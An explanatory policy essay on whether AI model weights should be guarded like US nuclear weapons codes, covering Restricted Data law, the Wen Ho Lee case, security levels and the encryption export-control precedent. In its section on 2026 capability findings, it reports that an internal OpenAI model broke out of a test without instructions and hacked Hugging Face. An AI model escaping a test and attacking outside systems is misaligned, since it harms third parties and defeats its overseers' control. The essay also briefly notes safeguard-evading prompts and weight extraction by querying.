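# Nuclear weapons codes and AI model weights: where the comparison breaks down

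## What weapons codes and model weights are, and how each is controlled

The United States has kept the design of nuclear weapons secret by statute since 1946, and that secrecy extends to software. Weapons laboratories use large computer programs to simulate how a nuclear weapon behaves. A weapons code is one of these programs together with its data files and input files. Some people now propose that governments guard the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models, the way they guard weapons codes. They would secure a model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. The weights and the model's architecture (the fixed plan of calculations that uses those numbers) are together enough to run the model. The question became practical in June 2026, when a US order restricted two AI models already on sale.

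Weapons codes and model weights are both computer files that cost a great deal to produce and very little to copy, and a government that loses a copy cannot recover it. Critics argue that four differences between the two keep weapons codes from serving as a precedent for weights. How much those differences matter depends on what the files contain and which rules already apply to them. Much of the public record on weapons codes comes from a single criminal case.

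### The parts of a weapons code

In 1993 and 1994 Wen Ho Lee, an engineer in the weapons design division of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, moved weapons files from the laboratory's secure computers to its open ones and copied them onto portable tapes. He made another tape in 1997. A grand jury indicted him on 59 counts in December 1999, and in September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one. Thirteen days later Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI Director Louis Freeh told the Senate that the tapes had held source codes, data files and input decks (Reno and Freeh 2000, *Statement for the Record*).

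The *Indictment* of Lee in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico defines source code as human-readable instructions for a calculation that simulates a physical event. Other software translates these into machine instructions. In a weapons code, the source code describes the physics. According to Reno and Freeh, the laboratories ran these programs to check by simulation whether a design was valid, and to compare predicted results with those of real test explosions. Los Alamos National Laboratory still describes its integrated codes in similar terms, as the mathematical description of the physical processes in a weapon and a statement of what the nation knows about how weapons work.

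Data files supply the numbers the program needs, including the properties of materials at different temperatures and densities and measurements from past tests. These files would be the hardest part for a newcomer to replace. Senator Richard Shelby, opening the hearing published as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The Wen Ho Lee Matter* (2001), said the data files on the tapes drew on more than 50 years of work and more than 1,000 nuclear tests.

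The input deck specifies the object to simulate, typically giving its materials and its exact shape and dimensions at the start of the simulation. The source code is general, so the same program can simulate a different weapon with a different deck. Reno and Freeh called the decks electronic blueprints. Of the three parts, the deck is the closest to what most people imagine a stolen weapons secret to be.

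Even a complete set needs a knowledgeable user. Dr Younger, a Los Alamos expert, testified that the codes, their databases and an input file could change the global strategic balance "combined with someone that knew how to use them". This estimate of the danger was disputed. Senator Richard Bryan acknowledged at the hearing that some experts disagreed about how useful the files would be to another state. Lee's defence argued that the material was already public, although Reno and Freeh objected that the defence's experts had never examined the tapes. The government did not charge Lee with espionage, and the FBI found no direct evidence that he had passed anything to a foreign government. The trial judge criticised the government's conduct when he took the plea. The account of what the parts of a code are for is therefore better supported than the claims about the consequences of losing them,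 which came mostly from officials defending a prosecution.

### Restricted Data and the born-secret doctrine

All the material on the tapes that the government cared about fell under one legal category, Restricted Data. Congress created the category in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and revised the Act in 1954. The Department of Energy's *RD/FRD Indicators* (2026), a booklet for officials who review documents, repeats the statutory definition, which covers all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and certain forms of uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The energy part of the definition now covers little, because the department has declassified almost everything about civilian power reactors.

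Because the definition covers "all data", it applies no matter who produced the information and whether or not an official has decided that disclosure would do harm. From this the government derived the doctrine that Restricted Data is born secret. In the Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997), a panel of weapons and policy experts wrote that data meeting the definition are "Born Classified" and stay classified indefinitely unless an authorised official expressly releases them. On that reading, a professor who worked out a weapon design alone, from published physics, would be creating a government secret as she wrote. The government relied on the doctrine in 1979, when it went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

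Other national security secrets are protected under an executive order, which a president can rewrite. An official with the proper authority has to decide that the information needs protection, and documents that contain only such information become public automatically on a set date or after a set event unless someone exempts them. Restricted Data is protected by statute and never becomes public automatically. Only the Department of Energy's reviewers can declassify a document that contains it.

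The doctrine may also explain a disagreement about the Lee files. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a briefing for members of Congress, describes the information in the indictment as not classified at the time. Reno and Freeh told the Senate that all of it was secret or confidential Restricted Data and that its status had never changed. Both accounts can be true if the files, unlike ordinary secrets, were Restricted Data because of their content, before any reviewer had looked at them and stamped them.

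### A line drawn by subject and purpose

Officials decide which weapons information to classify by what it is about and what it is for. Under the Code of Federal Regulations section *What are the classification and declassification presumptions?*, as it stood in August 2026, they presume that basic science is unclassified, including mathematics, chemistry, engineering and both theoretical and experimental physics. They presume that detailed designs and functional descriptions of nuclear explosives are Restricted Data, even for weapons long retired. They also presume that data on uranium and plutonium under ordinary conditions are unclassified, but that data on how materials behave under the conditions of a nuclear explosion are classified if they are "principally useful only for design and analysis of nuclear weapons". These presumptions are starting points for an official's argument and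 do not settle any particular case.

Classification guides turn these presumptions into detailed instructions. The 1997 review panel counted more than 50 guides at Department of Energy headquarters and about 800 at local sites. Under official guidance on weapons science, computational techniques unrelated to weapon design are open, but a description of a code that designers developed or used for weapons is secret, although the code's name is not. If a publicly available program happens to be useful for weapon design, the program stays open, but the fact that it is useful for that purpose is secret.

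Lee worked on both classified and unclassified codes. The *Lowe affidavit*, a sworn statement from the investigation, records his explanation that he had worked on five mathematical codes at Los Alamos, two of which were classified because they were used to develop nuclear weapons.

Because a code consists of separate files, officials can also classify it one file at a time. Lee had grouped his material into 19 archives, and prosecutors described the contents of many of them in the indictment. One archive held 55 files, 42 of them unclassified and 13 confidential. Another held 12 files, of which ten were unclassified, one was confidential and one was secret, and the archive as a whole was classified as Secret. One complete program on the tapes, a tool for comparing test results with predictions, was itself unclassified. A trained reviewer could open each file, see what it was, and decide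 whether it was classified.

The 1997 panel gave a practical reason for drawing the line where it is. Foreign physicists can rediscover a fact of nature, so keeping basic science secret can at best delay them. The details of how to use the fact are easier to protect, since there may be several routes to the same device and an outsider has to find one. Other countries could in theory rediscover the results of nuclear test explosions too, but few can run the experiment, and the panel thought these results could stay secret for a long time. It added that the holder of information can fully protect it only while able to restrict access to it.

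### Who uses the codes

The people who run weapons codes have security clearances, which means the government has vetted them and authorised them to see particular secrets. At Los Alamos in the 1990s, anyone could use the open part of the network without a clearance, but the secure part admitted only holders of a Q clearance, which the Department of Energy grants for access to secret and top secret Restricted Data. Reno and Freeh testified that before Lee made his tapes, only two computer systems in the world held the complete collection, one at Los Alamos and one at another national laboratory.

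A user with a clearance must also need the files for an official task, a condition known as need-to-know. The Department of Defense's *The Nuclear Weapons Handbook 2020* (2020) lists weapon design codes under Sigma 18, a subset of Restricted Data that covers information that would let a country build or improve a nuclear weapon with little research and no testing. The Department of Energy decides who may see this information, and even military staff with their own clearances must ask it for approval.

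These barriers depended heavily on the good faith of the people with access. A Q-cleared scientist who wanted to move a file from the secure side of the Los Alamos network to the open side had to mark it as unclassified, and the system accepted the mark. The procedure existed because scientists often brought open work to the faster secure machines and then took the results back. Lee used it to move classified files, spending nearly 40 hours on the downloads across 70 different days. The computers logged every step, but some of the files sat on the open system for more than five years before anyone noticed.

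There appears to be no public count of the people who use weapons codes, and the nearest figure is for those who build and support them. *Right Size* (Nikkel, 2010), a staffing study for the National Nuclear Security Administration (the agency that runs the US weapons laboratories), put the simulation and computing programme at 782 staff across the three laboratories. Of these, 483 worked on simulation and 299 on computing; the computing staff included people who kept the buildings running. Nikkel judged that the programme needed 930 staff. The figure of 782 is only a guide to scale because it leaves out designers who run the codes without building them.

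The team behind any one code is much smaller. In the early 2010s a review committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found about 17 full-time posts for each integrated code at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, down from about 25 in the mid-2000s. A typical code there had 750,000 to 1 million lines, plus about 3 million more in shared libraries, and a new one usually took 10 to 15 years to produce. The committee also complained that Livermore and Los Alamos had not systematically documented the physics and design of their codes and relied on the developers' own knowledge instead. Nikkel similarly found that universities do not teach many of the skills, and that a recruit may need five, ten or fifteen years beside experienced staff. Some of what protects a weapons code is therefore knowledge in people's heads, which someone who copied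 the code would not get.

Los Alamos also maintains MCNP, a program that calculates how particles such as neutrons travel through matter. Engineers need these calculations for reactors and for medical treatment, and the National Academies committee counted more than 10,000 MCNP users worldwide. The laboratory limits another program, which deals with related physics, to a small vetted group.

### What model weights are

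An AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. *Background*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), defines the weights as the numerical parameters that determine the output. Training produces these numbers, so developers do not write them themselves.

For a language model, training begins with an enormous body of text, which software cuts into small pieces called tokens, often trillions of them. The weights start out as more or less random numbers. The model takes in a run of tokens and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The software then measures the error. The usual measure, called the loss, is

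L = −log p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the model was certain and right, p is 1 and the loss is zero; the smaller p was, the larger the loss. For each weight w, the software calculates how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and moves the weight a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

new w = w − η × (∂L/∂w)

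Here η is a small number that sets the length of the step. Repeating these adjustments over the whole body of text leaves the model with numbers that let it predict text well, which requires a good deal of knowledge about the things the text describes. No step in the procedure puts a particular fact in a particular place, so a model that has learned some chemistry does not store it in a separate file.

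Once trained, a model's weights are easy to carry. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. (Shelby put the data Lee took at hundreds of megabytes.) Running a model of that size takes much more hardware than storing it.

A person can use a model without having its weights. Under hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on its own machines, and the user sends inputs over a network and receives outputs. The developer can watch for misuse, refuse some requests and close accounts. This control is imperfect. Users have found wordings that get around a model's safeguards, and some developers let customers train a hosted model further, which can also weaken the safeguards. But the developer can see much of this and respond.

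Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it on their own computers without permission and without the developer seeing what they do. They can also train it further at a small fraction of the cost of making it. NTIA points out that such training can remove the model's safeguards, and that whoever does this can then share the altered model. A developer that lets anyone download the weights, making the model "open-weight", cannot withdraw them. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point at which to stop the copying. Very large models are a partial exception, because most people must rent space in a commercial data centre to run one, and governments can make demands of data centres.

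Developers also have options between full release and hosted access, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers. This resembles how weapons codes are controlled, with a small approved group working with the files themselves. Hosted access for the general public has no counterpart for weapons codes, because no laboratory lets the public submit problems for a code to solve, even if it screens the answers.

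### Classification, export control and company security

People who call for governments to lock up model weights may mean any of three kinds of control, each of which applies to something different.

The rules on classified information apply wherever the information goes. They bind everyone who has accepted access to it, and the government's position is that, for Restricted Data, they bind everyone else too. Breaking them can be a crime. The government also claims to own classified information. In 1987, in return for access to it, Lee signed an agreement stating that such information "will forever remain the property of the United States Government".

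Export controls apply to transfers. The US government lists certain goods, software and technology, and a company needs a licence to send a listed item to certain countries or recipients, even though the item may be sold openly within the United States. The rules can also apply domestically. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. The Commerce Department can also require a licence for a specific transaction by sending the company an is-informed letter.

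Company security covers the firm's own copy of the weights. A developer that locks its weights away, limits which employees can reach them and sells only hosted access is protecting its property, much as it would protect a customer list. However careful it is, it may later decide to publish them. NTIA describes this as a choice that some developers have made. When people call a commercial model's weights secret, they normally mean that the company protects them, which does not require any official to have classified them.

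Suppose an AI company in California wants to show a file to an engineer who is a Canadian citizen. If the file is Restricted Data, she must have a clearance and a need to know, and so must an American colleague. If it is technology that requires an export licence for Canada, the company needs a licence before it shows her the file, but her American colleague can open it without one. If only company policy protects the file, her manager decides whether she can see it.

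Weapons codes are controlled under the strictest of these regimes. Taken literally, the proposal to treat model weights like weapons codes would put the weights under that regime too.

### The four alleged differences

Critics of the precedent rest their case on four claims.

- Nobody can open a file of weights and read off the weapons knowledge in it, as a trained reviewer can with source code or an input deck.
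- Whatever weapons knowledge the weights hold is mixed in with harmless ability in physics, chemistry and programming, so officials cannot sort it into a separate pile and lock up that pile alone.
- Private firms make and own the weights of frontier models, whereas weapons codes came out of laboratories that the government funds and directs.
- A frontier model gets its value from use by a very large number of people, while a weapons code does its job in the hands of a small group of cleared users.

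## The case for guarding weights as weapons codes are guarded

Supporters of the precedent start from what a thief would gain. Weapons codes condense decades of physics and test results, and weights condense a training run that took an enormous number of chips and a great deal of research. Someone who copies either one skips that work, and the copying takes only hours. Lee's downloads took nearly 40 hours, and a one-terabyte file of weights would cross a one-gigabit connection in a little over two.

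The argument is stronger for weights in one respect, because part of the expertise comes with the file. A weapons code still needs an expert to run it, whereas someone with a language model's weights and the hardware to run them can ask for help in plain English.

Supporters also believe that capable thieves are already trying. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that the Chinese Communist Party now seems to treat hacking as one of many tools for acquiring American technology. Supporters worry about insiders too. Mint's *AI national security threat* describes two cases from 2026, though neither, by its account, involved weights. In January a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, and in October US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse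 of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room.

### Weights and research ideas as the core information

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) turned these worries into a policy modelled on the control of weapons of mass destruction. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI. They point out that governments already restrict details of nuclear weapons design, and that people with access to them are vetted and continuously monitored. They argue that in AI, the weights and research ideas deserve this care.

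Hendrycks and colleagues include the weights because a developer loses control of a model once someone else has its weights. A thief could train the model to be better at causing harm. Research ideas can leak without anyone copying a file. They give the example of a researcher at a US company who visits an adversarial country, where officials will not let him leave until he describes his work.

Their main concern is that publication can't be reversed. They compare published weights to a "cookbook" for biological weapons that anyone could use indefinitely. They therefore conclude that publishing weights able to help make weapons of mass destruction may be far more dangerous than losing them to a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a state to build a biological weapon.

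For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues don't propose guarding weights as strictly as weapons codes. The officials in the Lee case feared what another state might do with his tapes, but Hendrycks and colleagues call security that could keep out a superpower "implausible". They aim instead to stop well-resourced terrorist groups and employees who would leak weights out of conviction. They say stronger security could take years of extreme focus and would drive away talent. Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most US AI companies, and many of their colleagues could not easily obtain a clearance. The remaining staff would have to move to an isolated site.

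Their objection also follows from the paper's main theory, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. On this theory, each great power holds back from a bid for AI dominance because its rivals would sabotage the project. The standoff is more stable when rivals can see what the others are building, and the paper lists espionage among the stabilizing factors. A government that completely sealed off its AI projects would make its rivals more nervous.

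They therefore ask for modest measures. Companies should give only the staff who need the weights access to them, require more than a password to log in, and run programmes to detect disloyal insiders. Governments should require tests in which experts try to break in, share what their intelligence agencies know about hackers' methods, and change the laws that keep firms from checking applicants thoroughly. Internationally, they want a ban on publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

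### What it would take to keep weights from a state

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), a commentary by Tschirhart and Stockton, uses a scale of five security levels devised by researchers at RAND, a US research organisation. The scale runs from SL1, which stops hobby hackers, to SL5, which has to stop the world's most capable espionage organisations. These can have more than 1,000 staff and spend years on one operation. They might recruit an AI company's employees, tamper with hardware before delivery, and measure a building's power use for clues about the models inside.

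Tschirhart and Stockton's starting point for the building is the Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), where US defence organisations handle highly classified material. A SCIF has thick walls and armed guards, its computers have no connection to outside networks, and staff may not bring phones or USB drives into certain zones. An AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would probably need more than most SCIFs provide, including its own isolated servers and a supply chain investigation to check for back doors in the equipment. Its staff would face background checks lasting months or years, followed by continuous monitoring. The commentary cites the National Security Agency (NSA), which after Edward Snowden's leaks began to require two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks.

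Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, said these rules would bind only small groups, because most work at an AI company does not require direct access to the full weights. That is close to the need-to-know rule for weapons codes. AI Frontiers later corrected its article to make clear that a project needs SL5 only if keeping out a determined state is critical.

Companies appear to be well short of that standard. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. SL3 is meant to stop organised criminals and insiders. This is one person's guess, since companies do not publish their levels.

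Even a perfectly secure building would not fully protect the weights, because companies sell access to the model. Nevo said there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights. Tschirhart and Stockton report that researchers have recovered whole chunks of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. They also mention distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate the answers of a larger one. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model this way. Weapons codes do not have this problem, because the public cannot query them.

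### Which proposals ask for classification

Proposals like these do not call for classifying weights, though readers often take them that way. Tschirhart and Stockton borrow the SCIF as a building design and do not ask the government to classify what is inside. Hendrycks and colleagues do not ask for classification in their information security proposals either, and their remark about clearances counts against it, since nobody can work with classified information without a clearance.

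In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington should treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision". The government, rather than each company, would then decide how much security is enough. A president could set security standards or pay for better security without classifying the weights or otherwise changing their legal status.

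Several other proposals also stop short of classification. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, asked the government to work with companies to raise security requirements at laboratories and data centres. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends putting protections in place before anyone builds a sufficiently capable system, because a government may be able to do much less once the weights get out. The timing resembles that of the born-secret doctrine, but the paper recommends security measures rather than classification. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* draws on export law and recommends technology control plans, the written procedures that defence contractors and universities use to decide which foreign employees may see controlled technology. Under these plans, most employees can work as before, and only a few cases need a licence.

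Some comparisons with nuclear policy concern the handling of hazards rather than secrecy. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), for example, would have the government treat AI as it treats nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons systems. The framework borrows a scale of hazard levels, based partly on the one for nuclear facilities, and the practice of stationing examiners inside companies. The essay series Situational Awareness does draw a parallel with secrecy, arguing that weights and research secrets should be protected against states. It cites 1939, when Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and other physicists tried to persuade Niels Bohr that they should keep their results on nuclear fission from the Nazis. They were proposing voluntary secrecy among scientists, seven years before Congress created Restricted Data.

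Leicht's *Locked Down* attributes the position closest to the full weapons-code regime to "security hawks" in August 2026. They think the government will inevitably take control of frontier AI, as states have done with earlier powerful technologies. Leicht also expects this, but he fears the concentration of power and wants to spread some of it. Government control is a broader idea than classification, though. His examples of the trend are restrictions on open-weight models, access for trusted partners only, and a shift of AI policy towards the intelligence agencies.

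US policy in June 2026 combined secrecy with voluntary cooperation. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* summarises an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, separate from the order against two models already on sale. It calls for a classified process to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models and a classified designation, "covered frontier model", controlled by the NSA director. It also specifies that it does not authorise compulsory licences or advance approval. The order therefore makes the government's test secret but does not restrict the weights. A presidential memo from the same month goes further on security, directing agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

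### The capability findings of 2026

Many of these proposals predate 2026, but events that year made them more urgent. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) recounts that in the spring Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, judged the cyber capability of its Mythos model hazardous enough to slow the model's release. According to Mint, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve reportedly held emergency briefings about the model with executives of major banks. A company that delays its own product gives up revenue, which makes its warning more credible than a rival's would be. But Anthropic was judging its own model, and a reputation for building powerful models can also be good for business.

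In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Leicht writes that an internal model was responsible and had broken out of a test without instructions to do so. This supports the argument of *Closing the AI Security Gap* that companies' security does not match the abilities of the models they use internally. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* also calls for government help with unreleased models. But keeping the weights secret would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running the model itself.

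A third finding came from the NSA and two other federal bodies, which stated on 2 December that frontier models had solved previously unsolved mathematical problems, and that this ability had "real implications" for the encryption that protects communications. Eurasia Review's *Arsonists At The Party*, an opinion piece hostile to the AI companies, quotes the passage at length. The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026) reports that the same statement said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The agencies expected the "inevitable widespread use" of such abilities by criminals and adversaries, among others, and advised organisations to prepare by adopting stronger encryption. They were therefore not relying on secrecy to keep the abilities in American hands.

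The biological argument in these writings depends more on forecasts. Wasil and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told a Senate committee in 2023 that AI systems could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues presented expert-level ability in virology as a threshold for a future ban. Leicht wrote in August 2026 that developers were applying techniques they had refined on software to the life sciences, which could produce cures and new pathogens. These claims are reasons to test models for biological and chemical capability before deciding how to protect them, but they do not show how much a particular model would help someone make a weapon.

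### What is known about nuclear capability

There is even less public evidence on nuclear weapons, which is a problem for an argument that starts from weapons codes. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss what terrorists might do with AI under two headings, biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and mention nuclear weapons mainly as a precedent for policy. The classified test in the June executive order measures cyber capability.

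Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to take part in testing AI safeguards because much of the knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is classified. Company testers without clearances cannot compare a model's answer about weapon design with a real design.

The results might also be secret. Officials already keep it secret when an open program turns out to be useful for weapon design. If they applied the same rule to AI models, they could find that a commercial model helps with weapon design without the public hearing about it. The lack of public findings is therefore weak evidence either way.

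### The premises that classification needs

The danger of theft is a good reason for strong security, but classification needs further support. The best argument for it is that a company can protect its weights perfectly for a year and then publish them. If publication is the one mistake that nobody can undo, the decision arguably should not belong to the company. Classification would take that decision away, but so would a simple ban on publishing the most dangerous weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues propose and which would not require anyone to hold a clearance. A supporter of classification has to show that such a ban would be too weak, perhaps because it would not control who sees the weights inside the company.

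Secrecy would also have to last long enough to be worthwhile. The 1997 panel on nuclear classification could expect nuclear test results to stay secret that long, but AI developers catch up with each other much faster. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models at about the level that American models reached six and a half months earlier, and notes that most Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models. That estimate averages dozens of tests, so the gap in a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. In one report that Mint cites, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI carried out complex cyberattacks in simulations. Supporters of guarding weights can reply that a few months are valuable if defenders use them to repair their systems, and that better protection against theft and distillation might lengthen the lead. These arguments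 support a temporary delay, while Restricted Data is classified with no expiry date.

Such strict security would greatly limit who could be hired. Tschirhart and Stockton cite an estimate that nearly half of top AI researchers come from China, and they doubt that investigators could clear a large fraction of the people a project under these rules would want to hire. RAND researchers who studied seven US systems of security rules, including the nuclear industry's, warned that overly strict requirements for AI companies could limit innovation and shut out small firms. Nevo points out that only small groups need access to the weights, which makes these drawbacks easier to accept as long as the research ideas stay unclassified. But Hendrycks and colleagues count those ideas as core information too, and far more employees work with the ideas than with the weights.

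Finally, the danger would have to be one that the law can classify. Restricted Data is a nuclear category, but the findings of 2026 concern hacking, and the fears for the future concern biology. A supporter must either show that the weights contain nuclear weapons knowledge or ask Congress for a new statute, perhaps modeled on the Atomic Energy Act. Either way, officials would have to be able to identify what in the file is secret.

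## The case that the comparison fails, and the positions in between

Critics of the precedent doubt that officials could identify anything of the kind in a file of weights, and they have three other objections. A difference defeats a precedent only if the missing feature helped to justify the original practice or make it workable. For example, a large model's weights take up hundreds of times more storage than the files Lee copied, but this does not affect the argument, since nobody kept weapons codes secret because of their size.

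All four alleged differences concern features of that kind, but they challenge different parts of the precedent. The claim that nobody can read weapons knowledge off the weights is about whether officials can apply secrecy at all, since reviewers classified weapons files by reading them. Showing that the weights are dangerous doesn't answer this objection, however great the danger. But the objection is narrower than it sounds, because a company or a government can lock up a file without reading it.

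The arguments from mixed knowledge and from wide use both concern what secrecy would sacrifice. If the same weights contain dangerous knowledge and harmless abilities, officials can't keep one secret without keeping the other secret too. If a model is valuable because millions of people use it, secrecy destroys most of that value. Someone who thinks the danger is great enough can accept both losses and still want secrecy.

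Private ownership affects who may set the rules. The government could set them at the weapons laboratories partly because it funded and directed the laboratories. It needs some other authority to set rules for a private company, which Congress can supply within constitutional limits. The government reads the born-secret doctrine as already binding private people, so private ownership may matter less for nuclear information than for information about hacking or biology.

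### Encryption as a rival precedent

Critics have their own precedent in the US export controls on encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War, nearly all demand for encryption was military, and the State Department treated every encryption product as a munition. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes what happened when civilians began to need encryption too.

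The government first tried something close to the weapons-code model. When academics started publishing on encryption in the 1970s, it sought the same "born classified" power that the Department of Energy claimed over atomic energy. The NSA hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on research and publication, but the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA for an opinion. After failing to control the research, officials turned to controlling encryption products.

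Munitions exporters needed a separate licence for each sale, naming the product and the customer. Approval could take months, and officials could refuse even if the buyer could easily get the same thing elsewhere. The Commerce Department had looser rules for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and took foreign suppliers into account. So it mattered a great deal whether an encryption product was military or civilian.

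Officials tried to draw that line by the strength of the encryption. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on quick approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits, or about a trillion possibilities. A personal computer of the time could break such a key in about a month. A 56-bit key, the length in the government's civilian standard, would take 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) times as long, or more than 5,000 years on the same machine. But no key length separated military uses from commercial ones, since, as Diffie and Landau point out, encryption good enough for a billion-dollar transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message.

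Meanwhile Philip Zimmermann, a programmer new to the field, combined several well-known techniques into an email program called PGP, with keys far longer than the rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year before the case was dropped. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that was easy to scan, and the government did not challenge it. The Commerce Department took over regulation of most encryption exports in 1996, and in January 2000 issued new rules that the industry saw as a victory. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, attribute the collapse of the controls to academic publication, open-source software and pressure from industry.

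In most respects, encryption is more like model weights than like a weapons code. Private companies sold it, ordinary businesses needed it, and nobody could separate the dangerous part from the useful part. The difference is that any competent programmer could read PGP's source code, which is why printing it in a book worked. The history of encryption controls is therefore no guide to controlling model weights, which nobody can read.

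The controls succeeded in part. Diffie and Landau call them "remarkably effective in diminishing the use of cryptography", both inside the United States and abroad. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales overseas, and building a strong version for home and a weak one for export was expensive, so companies tended to leave strong encryption out of both. Diffie and Landau worked for a computer company and sympathised with the industry, but the mechanism they describe is plausible. On their account, the government held back a commercial product that anyone could copy, and this left its own citizens with weaker security.

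### Where the encryption precedent is weak

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that open-weight models "resemble encryption more than centrifuges", the machines that enrich uranium. He says export controls work reasonably well on physical objects that officials can trace, and much less well on software that anyone can copy. Centrifuges are physical objects, but weapons codes are software that can be copied, as Lee's tapes showed. The government still kept those codes to a small group for a long time, so being easy to copy is not enough to defeat secrecy.

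Encryption spread because its methods were already in print and one person could turn them into a working program. Neither is true of a closed frontier model. Its weights are unpublished, and anyone who wants an equivalent set has to train one. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that a training programme at the 2026 frontier costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A cluster of 100,000 chips, the usual scale for this work, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws as much as 180 megawatts. In this respect, closed weights are more like weapons codes, which outsiders also found expensive to reproduce.

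That protection weakens over time. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, better training methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. At that rate, the computing power needed falls about 23-fold in three years, and cheaper hardware reduces the cost further. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that the best open Chinese models trail the best closed models in cyber skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025.

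Even a few months' lag can mean a large difference in capability. In July 2026 the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 known flaws in a piece of browser software. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, which was the most serious result possible. The best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so these results reflect what the models can do rather than what customers get. Encryption is therefore a good precedent for a model published last year, but a poor one for a model that a company finished training last week and has shown to nobody.

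### The critics' case against restriction

Critics have other arguments besides the encryption story. Writing about the June 2026 order, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argued that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. Officials can track a weapon by its serial number and visit the buyer to check how it is used, but a model that people reach over the internet has no serial number or warehouse. Customers sign up with an email address, can disguise where they are, and can pass the model's answers to anyone.

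The facts in R Street's own account do not quite support this. Anthropic, the company that received the order, had switched off both models worldwide by midnight. A developer can control access to a model it hosts because every question passes through its machines. Anthropic had no way to shut out only foreigners, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone. That gives R Street a good argument about the burden of the order, but it does not show that control is impossible.

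R Street also objects that a general-purpose service with hundreds of millions of users is not a "defense article", the legal term for weapons and the technical data that goes with them. That is a fair objection to treating weights like weapons codes, but it matters less for the order itself. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the Commerce Department was most likely relying on its own export regulations, which cover more than arms.

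R Street worries that, in the longer term, other countries will conclude they cannot depend on American models. Woodward and Rogoyski offer a precedent in satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars between them on their own systems. Weapons codes never created this problem, because no foreign business relied on them. But Woodward and Rogoyski also find that very few countries can afford to train a frontier model. Most would probably turn to open-weight models, many of the best of which are Chinese.

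Gomes thinks restriction shifts risk without reducing it. If people cannot get advanced models through auditable channels, he argues, they will use smuggled chips, offshore providers or tools their employers have banned. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. These figures are evidence that people evade restrictions on chips and workplace AI tools, but they are only indirect evidence about weights, since a smuggler cannot buy a closed model's weights on the open market.

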